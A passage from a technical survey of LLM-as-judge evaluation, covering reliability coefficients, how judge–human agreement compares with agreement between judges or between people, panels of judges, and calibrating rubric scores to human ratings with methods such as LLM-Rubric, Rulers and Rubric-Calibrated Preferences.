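| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Checking consistency requires comparing each claim with the article, which small models may do unreliably. Coherence depends more on taste, so people may apply different standards while the judges all apply the same one. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

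Residual hardness can also be high when raters agree, because the model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria. If every rater gives a summary 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, the model predicts something in between for both, so both cases look hard. This may affect the judges' results more than the human ones. Correlations between hardness and a measure of agreement were −0.83 to −0.87 among people, but weaker among judges (−0.37 to −0.62). Hardness for a single case is also a noisy average over a few raters, which weakens any correlation.

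A developer who sends people only the texts on which several judges disagree may miss many that people find hard. In this study, about 47% of the cases that were easy for the judges were hard for people, not much less than the 53% among cases that were hard for the judges. Simple features such as length, wording and the number of digits in a summary helped only a little in finding cases that were easy for people and hard for judges. Given one such case and one other case, a classifier based on these features ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

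### What reliability coefficients measure

Developers without human labels sometimes report a reliability coefficient instead. Zhu's test with science answers showed that one such coefficient, KR-20, depends mainly on how much the answers differ in quality.

Some errors can raise the coefficient. If Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge in that test, had made its mistakes at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. The actual figure was 0.52 because the mistakes were concentrated in certain questions and answers. A judge that wrongly accepts several claims in the same answer makes that answer look consistently good. Halo would have a similar effect, because a judge that gave every criterion the same score, based on a general impression, would appear perfectly consistent.

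Zhu found similar problems with two statistics meant for pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index compares scores' typical distance from the pass mark with their error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a result would match the one the same answer would get on a much longer checklist. The table compares both statistics with Haiku's actual accuracy.

| Claims needed to pass (of 10) | Haiku's actual accuracy | Dependability, Haiku | Dependability, perfect marker | Livingston–Lewis, Haiku | Livingston–Lewis, perfect marker |
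|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

At the two lower pass marks, Haiku gets higher values on both statistics than a marker who makes no mistakes. Haiku was lenient, which moved many scores further above the pass mark and made the decisions look safer. The perfect marker gets low values because both statistics treat the ten claims as a sample, and an answer that passes on these ten might fail on another ten.

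These statistics help a developer decide whether a checklist is long enough. To find out how often the judge is wrong, a developer needs correct labels for at least some texts. Checked against such labels, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

Zhu also comments on Feuer and colleagues, who used a related coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, to compare judges. All their judges scored the same benchmark, so differences between the texts cannot explain differences in alpha. But a higher alpha doesn't mean a more accurate judge, because clustered mistakes can raise it.

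### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of correlation: between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people. Its main data are 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored each answer.

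| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

Task quality covers requirements a rater can check. Mukherjee and colleagues consider the other two criteria subjective. On those two, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. Someone who saw only the first column might think the judges were as good as a panel of human raters.

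Judgements about hallucinations can be subjective, even though an answer either contains false information or doesn't. The judges had to rely on general knowledge without looking anything up, and the human raters did not agree closely either.

Random error lowers all three correlations, so it could in principle explain the gap. A standard formula from measurement theory gives a way to check. If judges and people responded to the same quality and differed only by independent random errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be

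$$r_{JH} = \sqrt{r_{JJ} \times r_{HH}}$$

where $r_{JJ}$ is the correlation between two judges and $r_{HH}$ the correlation between two people. For linguistic acceptability, this gives $\sqrt{0.356 \times 0.357} = 0.36$, well above the actual 0.21. For hallucinations, the expected figure is again 0.36 and the actual one 0.24. For task quality, the figures are closer (0.50 and 0.42). The judges must therefore have had something in common that people did not share, especially on the two subjective criteria.

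Mukherjee and colleagues present the same comparison in terms of angles. Subtract the average from a judge's scores and treat the resulting list of numbers as an arrow, with one dimension for each answer. Do the same for a person's scores. The angle $\theta$ between the two arrows is related to Pearson's correlation by

$$\cos\theta = |r|$$

A correlation of 1 gives an angle of 0°, and a correlation of 0 gives 90°. If $r = 0.5$, the angle is 60°, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. The judge's scores then explain $r^2 = 25\%$ of the variance in the person's scores.

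For a single criterion, the angle contains no information beyond the size of the correlation, and it can make differences look smaller. To compare judges and people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues measured both the judges and one person against the average of the other two people's scores. On linguistic acceptability, the judges' average angle to this reference was 75.4° and the person's was 64.4°. These angles correspond to correlations of 0.25 and 0.43, a difference that looks smaller when expressed as 11 degrees.

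It is easier to correlate well with the average of several people's scores than with one person's, and using the average here could have reversed the result. On task quality, the judges' average correlation with one person's scores was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people, but with the mean of all three people's scores it was 0.519.

The contrast between checkable and subjective criteria held in all three subject areas, but it is based on only one checkable criterion. Results also varied by language. In Bengali, the correlation between two judges was 0.227 higher than the correlation between a judge and a person, but in Telugu the difference was only 0.005.

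The study's second dataset contains answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Across four criteria, the average correlation was 0.18 between two judges and 0.09 between a judge and the human score. These figures are harder to interpret because the data do not identify individual raters. We therefore cannot calculate the correlation between people, or tell how much of the shortfall comes from noisy human labels.

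One question in this dataset came from someone whose local health centre demanded money from patients. According to the researchers, models focused on how to file a complaint, while people also cared about the risk of retaliation by a clinic the patient depends on. This illustrates how judges might share a narrower idea of a good answer than people do, but it is one of only four examples that the researchers selected by hand.

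### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Agreement between a judge's repeated scores is even weaker evidence than agreement between judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models used the same rubric to score 300 answers from 0 to 100, and scored each answer three times. Nine people scored the same answers.

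| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average points above human score | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was the more consistent judge but agreed less with people. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531, more than either judge's did with the human average. Error in the human scores cannot explain this, because the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967. By the formula above, the judges' scores would have correlated with people's at about 0.73 if the judges and the people had all responded to the same quality.

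Such close human agreement is unusual for open-ended text. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, far weaker than the models developers evaluate today. Both judges' scores also correlated much more strongly with people's on factual questions (0.592 for Llama and 0.678 for Qwen) than on reasoning questions (0.076 and 0.130). The study's correlations are therefore a poor guide to how current judges perform.

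Consistency also depends on how a developer runs the model. In Sunkavalli's audit, the temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores. Lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores more repeatable without improving its judgement.

### What a panel of judges can correct

A panel averages the scores of several judges or takes a majority vote. This removes errors that differ from judge to judge but keeps the errors they share. If one judge has a correlation of $r_1$ with a human reference, and any two judges correlate at $r_{JJ}$, the average of $k$ similar judges has a correlation of

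$$r_k = r_1 \sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\, r_{JJ}}}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $r_1 / \sqrt{r_{JJ}}$. The more the judges agree with one another, the less each new one adds. If they always gave identical scores, a hundred judges would be no better than one.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the effect for panels of up to five judges. The table gives the angles to the average of two people's scores, so smaller angles are better.

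| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |

Two judges were enough to match the reference better than another person did on task quality, but five were not enough on the subjective criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would not be enough, with angles of 66.5° for linguistic acceptability and 64.6° for hallucinations.

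That estimate is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that each additional judge helps about 60% as much as the one before, but under the formula for averages the improvements shrink more slowly. The formula predicts 65.1° for five judges on hallucinations, close to the measured 65.5°. It also predicts that about eight similar judges would match one person on that criterion and that a very large panel would reach about 60.5°. For linguistic acceptability, the predicted limit is 65.0°, which is too close to the person's 64.4° to tell which is better.

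But matching one person is a low standard for a large panel. By the same formula, a very large panel of people would correlate at about 0.72 with the reference on linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.42 for a very large panel of judges. On hallucinations, the figures would be 0.73 and 0.49. Shared errors would account for the difference, and adding more judges of the same kind would not remove them.

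Averaging also does not remove severity that the judges share. In Sunkavalli's audit, 11 of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays below the human scores, and the average of all 12 would still have been 88 points too low. Replacing one panel member could shift everyone's scores, as the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have done.

Choosing judges from different companies is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Among the 14 untrained judges in Mukherjee and colleagues' health data, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. The most similar pair, Qwen3-Next and GPT-4o, had a similarity of 0.72, compared with an average of 0.16 for all pairs. Judges from different companies also often made the same mistakes on Rao and Callison-Burch's nine panels.

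The same problem affects methods that use agreement among judges to improve a rubric. CalibratedRubric drops criteria on which judges disagree, so it keeps any criterion that they all misread in the same way. Han and Kim's edits to disputed clauses made judges agree more with each other on SummEval, but did not detectably increase their agreement with people.

Before relying on a panel, a developer can compare it with people on each criterion, leaving out one human rater at a time as in the Alternative Annotator Test. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that a panel's agreement with people can differ between criteria, so a panel may be good enough for checking task requirements but not for judging whether the language sounds natural.

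## Fitting rubric scores to human ratings

Adding more judges to a panel doesn't correct a severity they all share, but a developer who has some human ratings can correct it directly. In a method called calibration, the judge scores each criterion, and a statistical model fitted to texts that people have also rated uses those scores to predict the human rating. Unlike fine-tuning, calibration leaves the judge unchanged. Fine-tuning can raise a judge's accuracy, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that it can also stretch the judge's scores to more than twice the spread of human ratings.

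### Scales, weights and raters

The simplest calibration corrects for a difference in scale by giving the judge's scores the same average and spread as people's ratings. Suppose a judge's coherence scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and people's ratings of the same texts average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. A judge's score of $c$ then becomes $4.0 + (1.0/0.5)(c - 3.0)$, so a 3.5 becomes a 5.0.

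If the gaps between levels are uneven, the developer can instead use quantile matching, which matches scores by rank. Suppose the judge gives a 2 to the lowest 30% of texts, a 3 to the next 40% and a 4 to the rest, while people give 1, 4 and 5 in the same proportions. Quantile matching turns the judge's 2 into a 1, its 3 into a 4 and its 4 into a 5. Neither method can reverse the judge's ordering of two texts.

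Learned weights can reverse it. In this made-up example, a judge scores four summaries on two criteria, and people rate them overall.

| Factual consistency | Fluency | Human rating | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In a regression, 0.8 × consistency + 0.2 × fluency reproduces the human ratings. Equal weights would have given the second and third summaries the same score. Developers often set such weights by hand. *Taming Variability* (2025), for example, uses 0.60 for correctness, 0.20 for faithfulness, 0.15 for completeness and 0.05 for clarity.

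Raters may also weigh criteria differently. If one rater uses the weights above and another uses 0.3 for consistency and 0.7 for fluency, their ratings of the third summary will be 3.6 and 2.6. A model fitted to their average predicts 3.1, half a point off for both. A rater-specific model learns a separate formula for each rater, but it needs enough ratings from each.

### What a change of scale can fix

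*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets with five-level ratings, including SummEval and a set of multi-turn dialogues. The judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models. Quantile matching reduced the median error on texts held back for testing from about 0.77 of a level to 0.53, and raised exact matches with human ratings from about 42% to 55%. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings, pooled over all methods, was 0.494 both before and after calibration, so the judges became no better at telling which texts people preferred.

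These corrections need few labels. With 200 labelled texts, the error was typically 5% to 6% above the lowest reached in the same run, and with 100 it was about 9% above. The exception was BiGGen Bench, where no method calibrated the scores as well as on the other datasets, probably because every item has its own rubric and a single correction cannot suit hundreds of them.

A correction can also lose information by moving scores that were already right. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), calibration turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s on one set of summaries, and its Kendall's tau for completeness fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Changing the scale also cannot separate texts with the same score, which is a problem because judges' scores tend to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that preferred responses often scored above 8 out of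 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower.

Matching the human spread can even increase the error. If the judge's scores and the human ratings have the same average and the same standard deviation $s$, and correlate at $r$, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference) is

$$\text{RMSE} = s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

Giving every text the average human rating produces an error of $s$, so the matched scores have a larger error than this constant whenever $r$ is below 0.5. Regression avoids this by pulling predictions towards the average. This reduces the error to $s\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, but the predictions include fewer very high and very low scores than people give. A developer therefore has to choose between the smallest error and scores that are spread out like human ratings.

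### LLM-Rubric

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a 2024 conference) combines learned weights with rater-specific parameters to predict how satisfied, on a scale of 1 to 4, a particular person would be with a conversation between a user and an IT-help chatbot.

LLM-Rubric uses nine questions. One asks about overall satisfaction, and the others cover naturalness, redundancy, conciseness, the number of turns and four aspects of the chatbot's sources and citations. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each question in a separate call. LLM-Rubric keeps the probability of every possible answer instead of only the most likely one. For conciseness, the probabilities of levels 1 to 4 might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2.

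All the probabilities together form a list $\mathbf{x}$, which goes into a small neural network with two hidden layers:

$$\mathbf{z}_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1; \mathbf{x}]\big), \qquad \mathbf{z}_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)[1; \mathbf{z}_1]\big)$$

$$\hat{p}_a(y_i) = \text{softmax}\big((V_i + V_i^a)[1; \mathbf{z}_2]\big)$$

The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V_i$ are the same for every rater, and those with a superscript $a$ are adjustments for rater $a$. The 1 in front of each list lets the network add a constant, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The softmax turns the result into probabilities for rater $a$'s possible answers to question $i$. The final prediction is the probability-weighted average of those answers, as in G-Eval.

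The network first learns to predict people's answers to all nine questions, which helps it find useful patterns. It then trains further on their satisfaction ratings alone.

The training data were 250 synthetic conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, in which GPT-3.5 played both user and assistant. Three of 24 professional annotators rated each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings remained after quality checks. Hashemi and colleagues tested the network on these with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all ratings of each conversation in the same fold. They then trained it on all the synthetic data and tested it on 223 real conversations. Thirteen of the same annotators had held these conversations with three of the chatbots and rated their own conversations. The table shows the results on the real conversations.

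| Prediction of satisfaction | RMSE | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the training data | 0.82 | – |
| Judge's answer, uncalibrated | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Satisfaction question only, calibrated | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, no rater-specific parameters | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.350 |

On the synthetic conversations, the error likewise fell by about half, from 0.856 to 0.396, but the uncalibrated judge is a weak baseline because it did worse than predicting the same rating for every conversation.

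The error and correlation reported for LLM-Rubric also cannot both describe all 223 ratings together. The error from always predicting a constant implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.82. With a correlation of 0.35, the smallest possible error is then 0.82 × √(1 − 0.35²), or 0.77, far above the reported 0.42. Both figures could be right if the correlations were averages within raters, but then much of the low error would come from learning how generous each rater is. Both measures improved, so calibration probably helped, but the size of the remaining error is uncertain.

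### Rulers

Rulers, introduced in January 2026, keeps the same 200 or so human labels for the last step and puts more structure before it. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, divide the method into three stages:

1. **Fix the specification.** A model converts the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, with score boundaries and rules for evidence. The software stores this version and uses it unchanged for every text.
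2. **Answer the checklist with evidence.** The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and supports its scores with quotations. A program checks that the quoted words appear in the text.
3. **Calibrate.** A regression combines the scores for each quality, along with their squares and products, into one number. Quantile matching then converts that number to the human scale.

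For example, if the judge gives the five organisation items scores of 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1, the text gets 6 of 10 points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

Hong and colleagues tested Rulers on student essays, essays by English learners, summaries and WebNLG, a set of short texts written from structured facts. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa with human scores when GPT-4o mini is the judge. "Direct score" means one overall score from the original rubric.

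| Method | Student essays | Learner essays | Summaries | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.458 | 0.240 | 0.328 | 0.492 |
| Direct score, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.345 | 0.366 | 0.561 |
| Rulers | 0.708 | 0.529 | 0.398 | 0.614 |
| Rulers without a fixed specification | 0.677 | 0.506 | 0.341 | 0.548 |
| Rulers without quoted evidence | 0.683 | 0.509 | 0.374 | 0.561 |
| Rulers without quantile matching | 0.657 | 0.491 | 0.340 | 0.504 |

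Calibrating the direct score accounts for about a third of the gain on both sets of essays and slightly more than half on the summaries and WebNLG. The rest is harder to attribute. On the student essays, Rulers beat the calibrated direct score by 0.166, but removing the fixed specification lowered its result by only 0.031, and removing the evidence lowered it by 0.024. Both drops are smaller than the standard errors of the reduced versions.

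The remaining gain on essays most likely comes from the regression that learns how to combine several checklist-based scores, which no ablation removed. The other methods had only their single final score calibrated, so the regression could not learn which of their criteria mattered. Fitting the regression to the separate criterion scores from a plain rubric would show whether the checklist adds anything beyond learned weights.

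More inputs also require more labels. On the summaries, Rulers trailed the calibrated direct score with 50 labelled examples (0.281 against 0.362) and overtook it only with about 150. With the two Llama 3.1 models as judges, CheckEval's checklists did better than Rulers on summaries even without calibration. All four judges in the study date from 2024, so newer models may gain less from the extra structure.

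### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

A rubric can also put separate comparisons on one scale. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, September 2026) applies this idea to document relevance, meaning how well a document meets the need behind a search query.

The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, first compares documents for the same query in groups of ten. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a score $\theta_i$ for each document, so that the difference between two scores determines the probability that the judge prefers one document to the other. Adding 5 to every score for a query would not change these probabilities. The best document for a query with no good documents can therefore score as high as the best document for a query with many.

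To correct this, the judge also answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document. They ask whether the document is on topic, contains useful information, discusses the particular thing in the query, answers the question directly and treats it in depth. Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers, links the two sets of results:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_c(\tau_j\theta_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c)}}$$

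Each criterion $c$ has a difficulty $\beta_c$ and a discrimination $\gamma_c$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates better documents from worse ones. Both are the same for all queries. Each query $j$ has an offset $\alpha_j$ and a stretching factor $\tau_j$, which the method estimates from the judge's answers.

The criterion "answers the question directly" has a difficulty of 0.71 and a discrimination of 1.16. Two documents from different queries might each have a comparison score of 1.0. If $\tau_j$ is 1 for both queries and their offsets are 0.5 and −1.5, the documents' calibrated scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Their chances of a "yes" on this criterion are then 71% and 20%, even though their comparison scores are equal.

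This method fits the judge's scores to its own answers without using human labels, so human grades provide a separate test. Schmidt and colleagues collected 7,080 grades of 2,268 documents from 46 annotators. The Spearman correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after. Calibration did not change the order of documents within each query, so the entire gain came from making scores comparable across queries.

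The uncalibrated scores were not meant for comparing queries, so 0.538 is an easy baseline to beat. The share of criteria that a document passes would be a harder baseline, because it already means the same thing for every query. Schmidt and colleagues used that share to compare search systems and distinguished about as many pairs of systems as they did with the full method. The full method's comparisons added a finer order within each query, which three other judge models clearly preferred.

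The annotators also answered questions much like the judge's, which probably raised agreement. Grades that a US standards agency collected years earlier are a more independent check. A smaller Qwen judge's calibrated scores correlated with those grades at 0.65 for one set of documents and 0.60 for another. The correlations for single documents in the new study were higher, at 0.75 to 0.83.

### New tasks and new raters

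A calibration is most useful if it works on texts that nobody has rated. Hashemi and colleagues' move from synthetic to real conversations is an easy test of this, because the subject, the chatbots and the raters stayed the same. For a new rater, LLM-Rubric would have no personal parameters. The version without them had a correlation of 0.198, which gives a rough idea of how well it would predict a new rater's ratings.

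In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) chose 32 recorded conversations between strangers, who had reported how well each one went. They adjusted each judge's scores so that their average and spread matched those reports, then applied the same corrections to 200 phone-style calls in which people booked or changed flights with an AI system or a human agent. The average distance between different judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29.

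The correction put the judges on a common scale but did not make them good at judging the calls. When asked which of two calls handled the task better, people agreed with the majority of other raters 84.2% of the time. Always picking the shorter call was right 65.0% of the time, and no judge did better. The correction could not have changed this, because it never reorders calls. A small distance between judges is also weak evidence by itself, because a correction that gave every call the same score would reduce that distance to 0.

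On the original conversations, the best judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's reports. By the formula for matched scores, the judge's error after matching would be about 17% larger than the error from predicting the same constant for every conversation.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured how often a correction fitted on one domain does harm when applied to another. Thirteen judges, mostly small open models, estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, from maths to summarisation. The transferred corrections did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for corrections fitted on 16 labels from the new domain. The two kinds of correction used different formulas, so the new labels may not explain the whole difference. The labels came from automatic checks of correctness, and corrections fitted to human ratings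 of quality might transfer better or worse.

The right correction can vary even within one field. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports a simple linear correction for retail calls, where judges and people correlated above 0.9, but warns that calibration depends on the domain. This evidence suggests that collecting a small set of new labels is more useful than applying a more elaborate correction from another domain.

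### Whether calibration counts as validity

A fitted model can predict human ratings even if its criteria don't measure what their names suggest. In LLM-Rubric, GPT-3.5's answers to the redundancy question had a correlation of 0.03 with people's answers, which rose to 0.279 after calibration. The calibration network also used the judge's answers to the other eight questions and each rater's past habits, and most of the improvement probably came from those. A developer who saw a poor redundancy score might try to make the chatbot less repetitive, even though the score may have little to do with repetition.

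The network could also have learned a shortcut, predicting low satisfaction whenever all four questions about sources scored zero. One chatbot had no access to documents, so its conversations contained no citations and the network received zeros for all four questions. Raters gave this chatbot's synthetic conversations an average satisfaction of 2.3, compared with 2.9 to 3.1 for the other four chatbots. In the real conversations, it averaged 2.67, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for the other two, so a shortcut learned from the synthetic data would have made its predicted scores too low. Hashemi and colleagues did not test whether the network had learned this shortcut.

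Calibration also reproduces the raters' mistakes. A model fitted to the Topical-Chat labels, for example, would learn to credit replies for using a fact when there was none to use, and its agreement with the raters would rise. Hashemi and colleagues say that their network, which predicts individual raters' scores, "does not produce ground truth". Users must still decide whose predicted ratings to trust and how to combine them. The researchers suggest an average for most purposes, but a law firm searching for relevant documents might prefer the maximum, so that it reviews any document that at least one lawyer would have wanted to see.

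None of this matters much if the goal is only to predict ratings. For example, a company may want to predict how its own reviewers would rate next week's conversations with the same chatbot. The model's accuracy on unseen conversations rated by those reviewers is direct evidence of how well it can do this, regardless of what the redundancy question measures. In measurement terms, this accuracy is convergent evidence for interpreting the score as "what these reviewers would say about conversations like these".

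The same evidence does not support using the criterion scores for diagnosis or training a chatbot to raise the predicted rating. Training would change the conversations. If citations accompanied user satisfaction in the earlier conversations, the chatbot might learn to add citations that nobody needs. For those uses, a developer can test the calibrated score with controlled edits. For example, repeating a paragraph should worsen the redundancy score but barely change the naturalness score.
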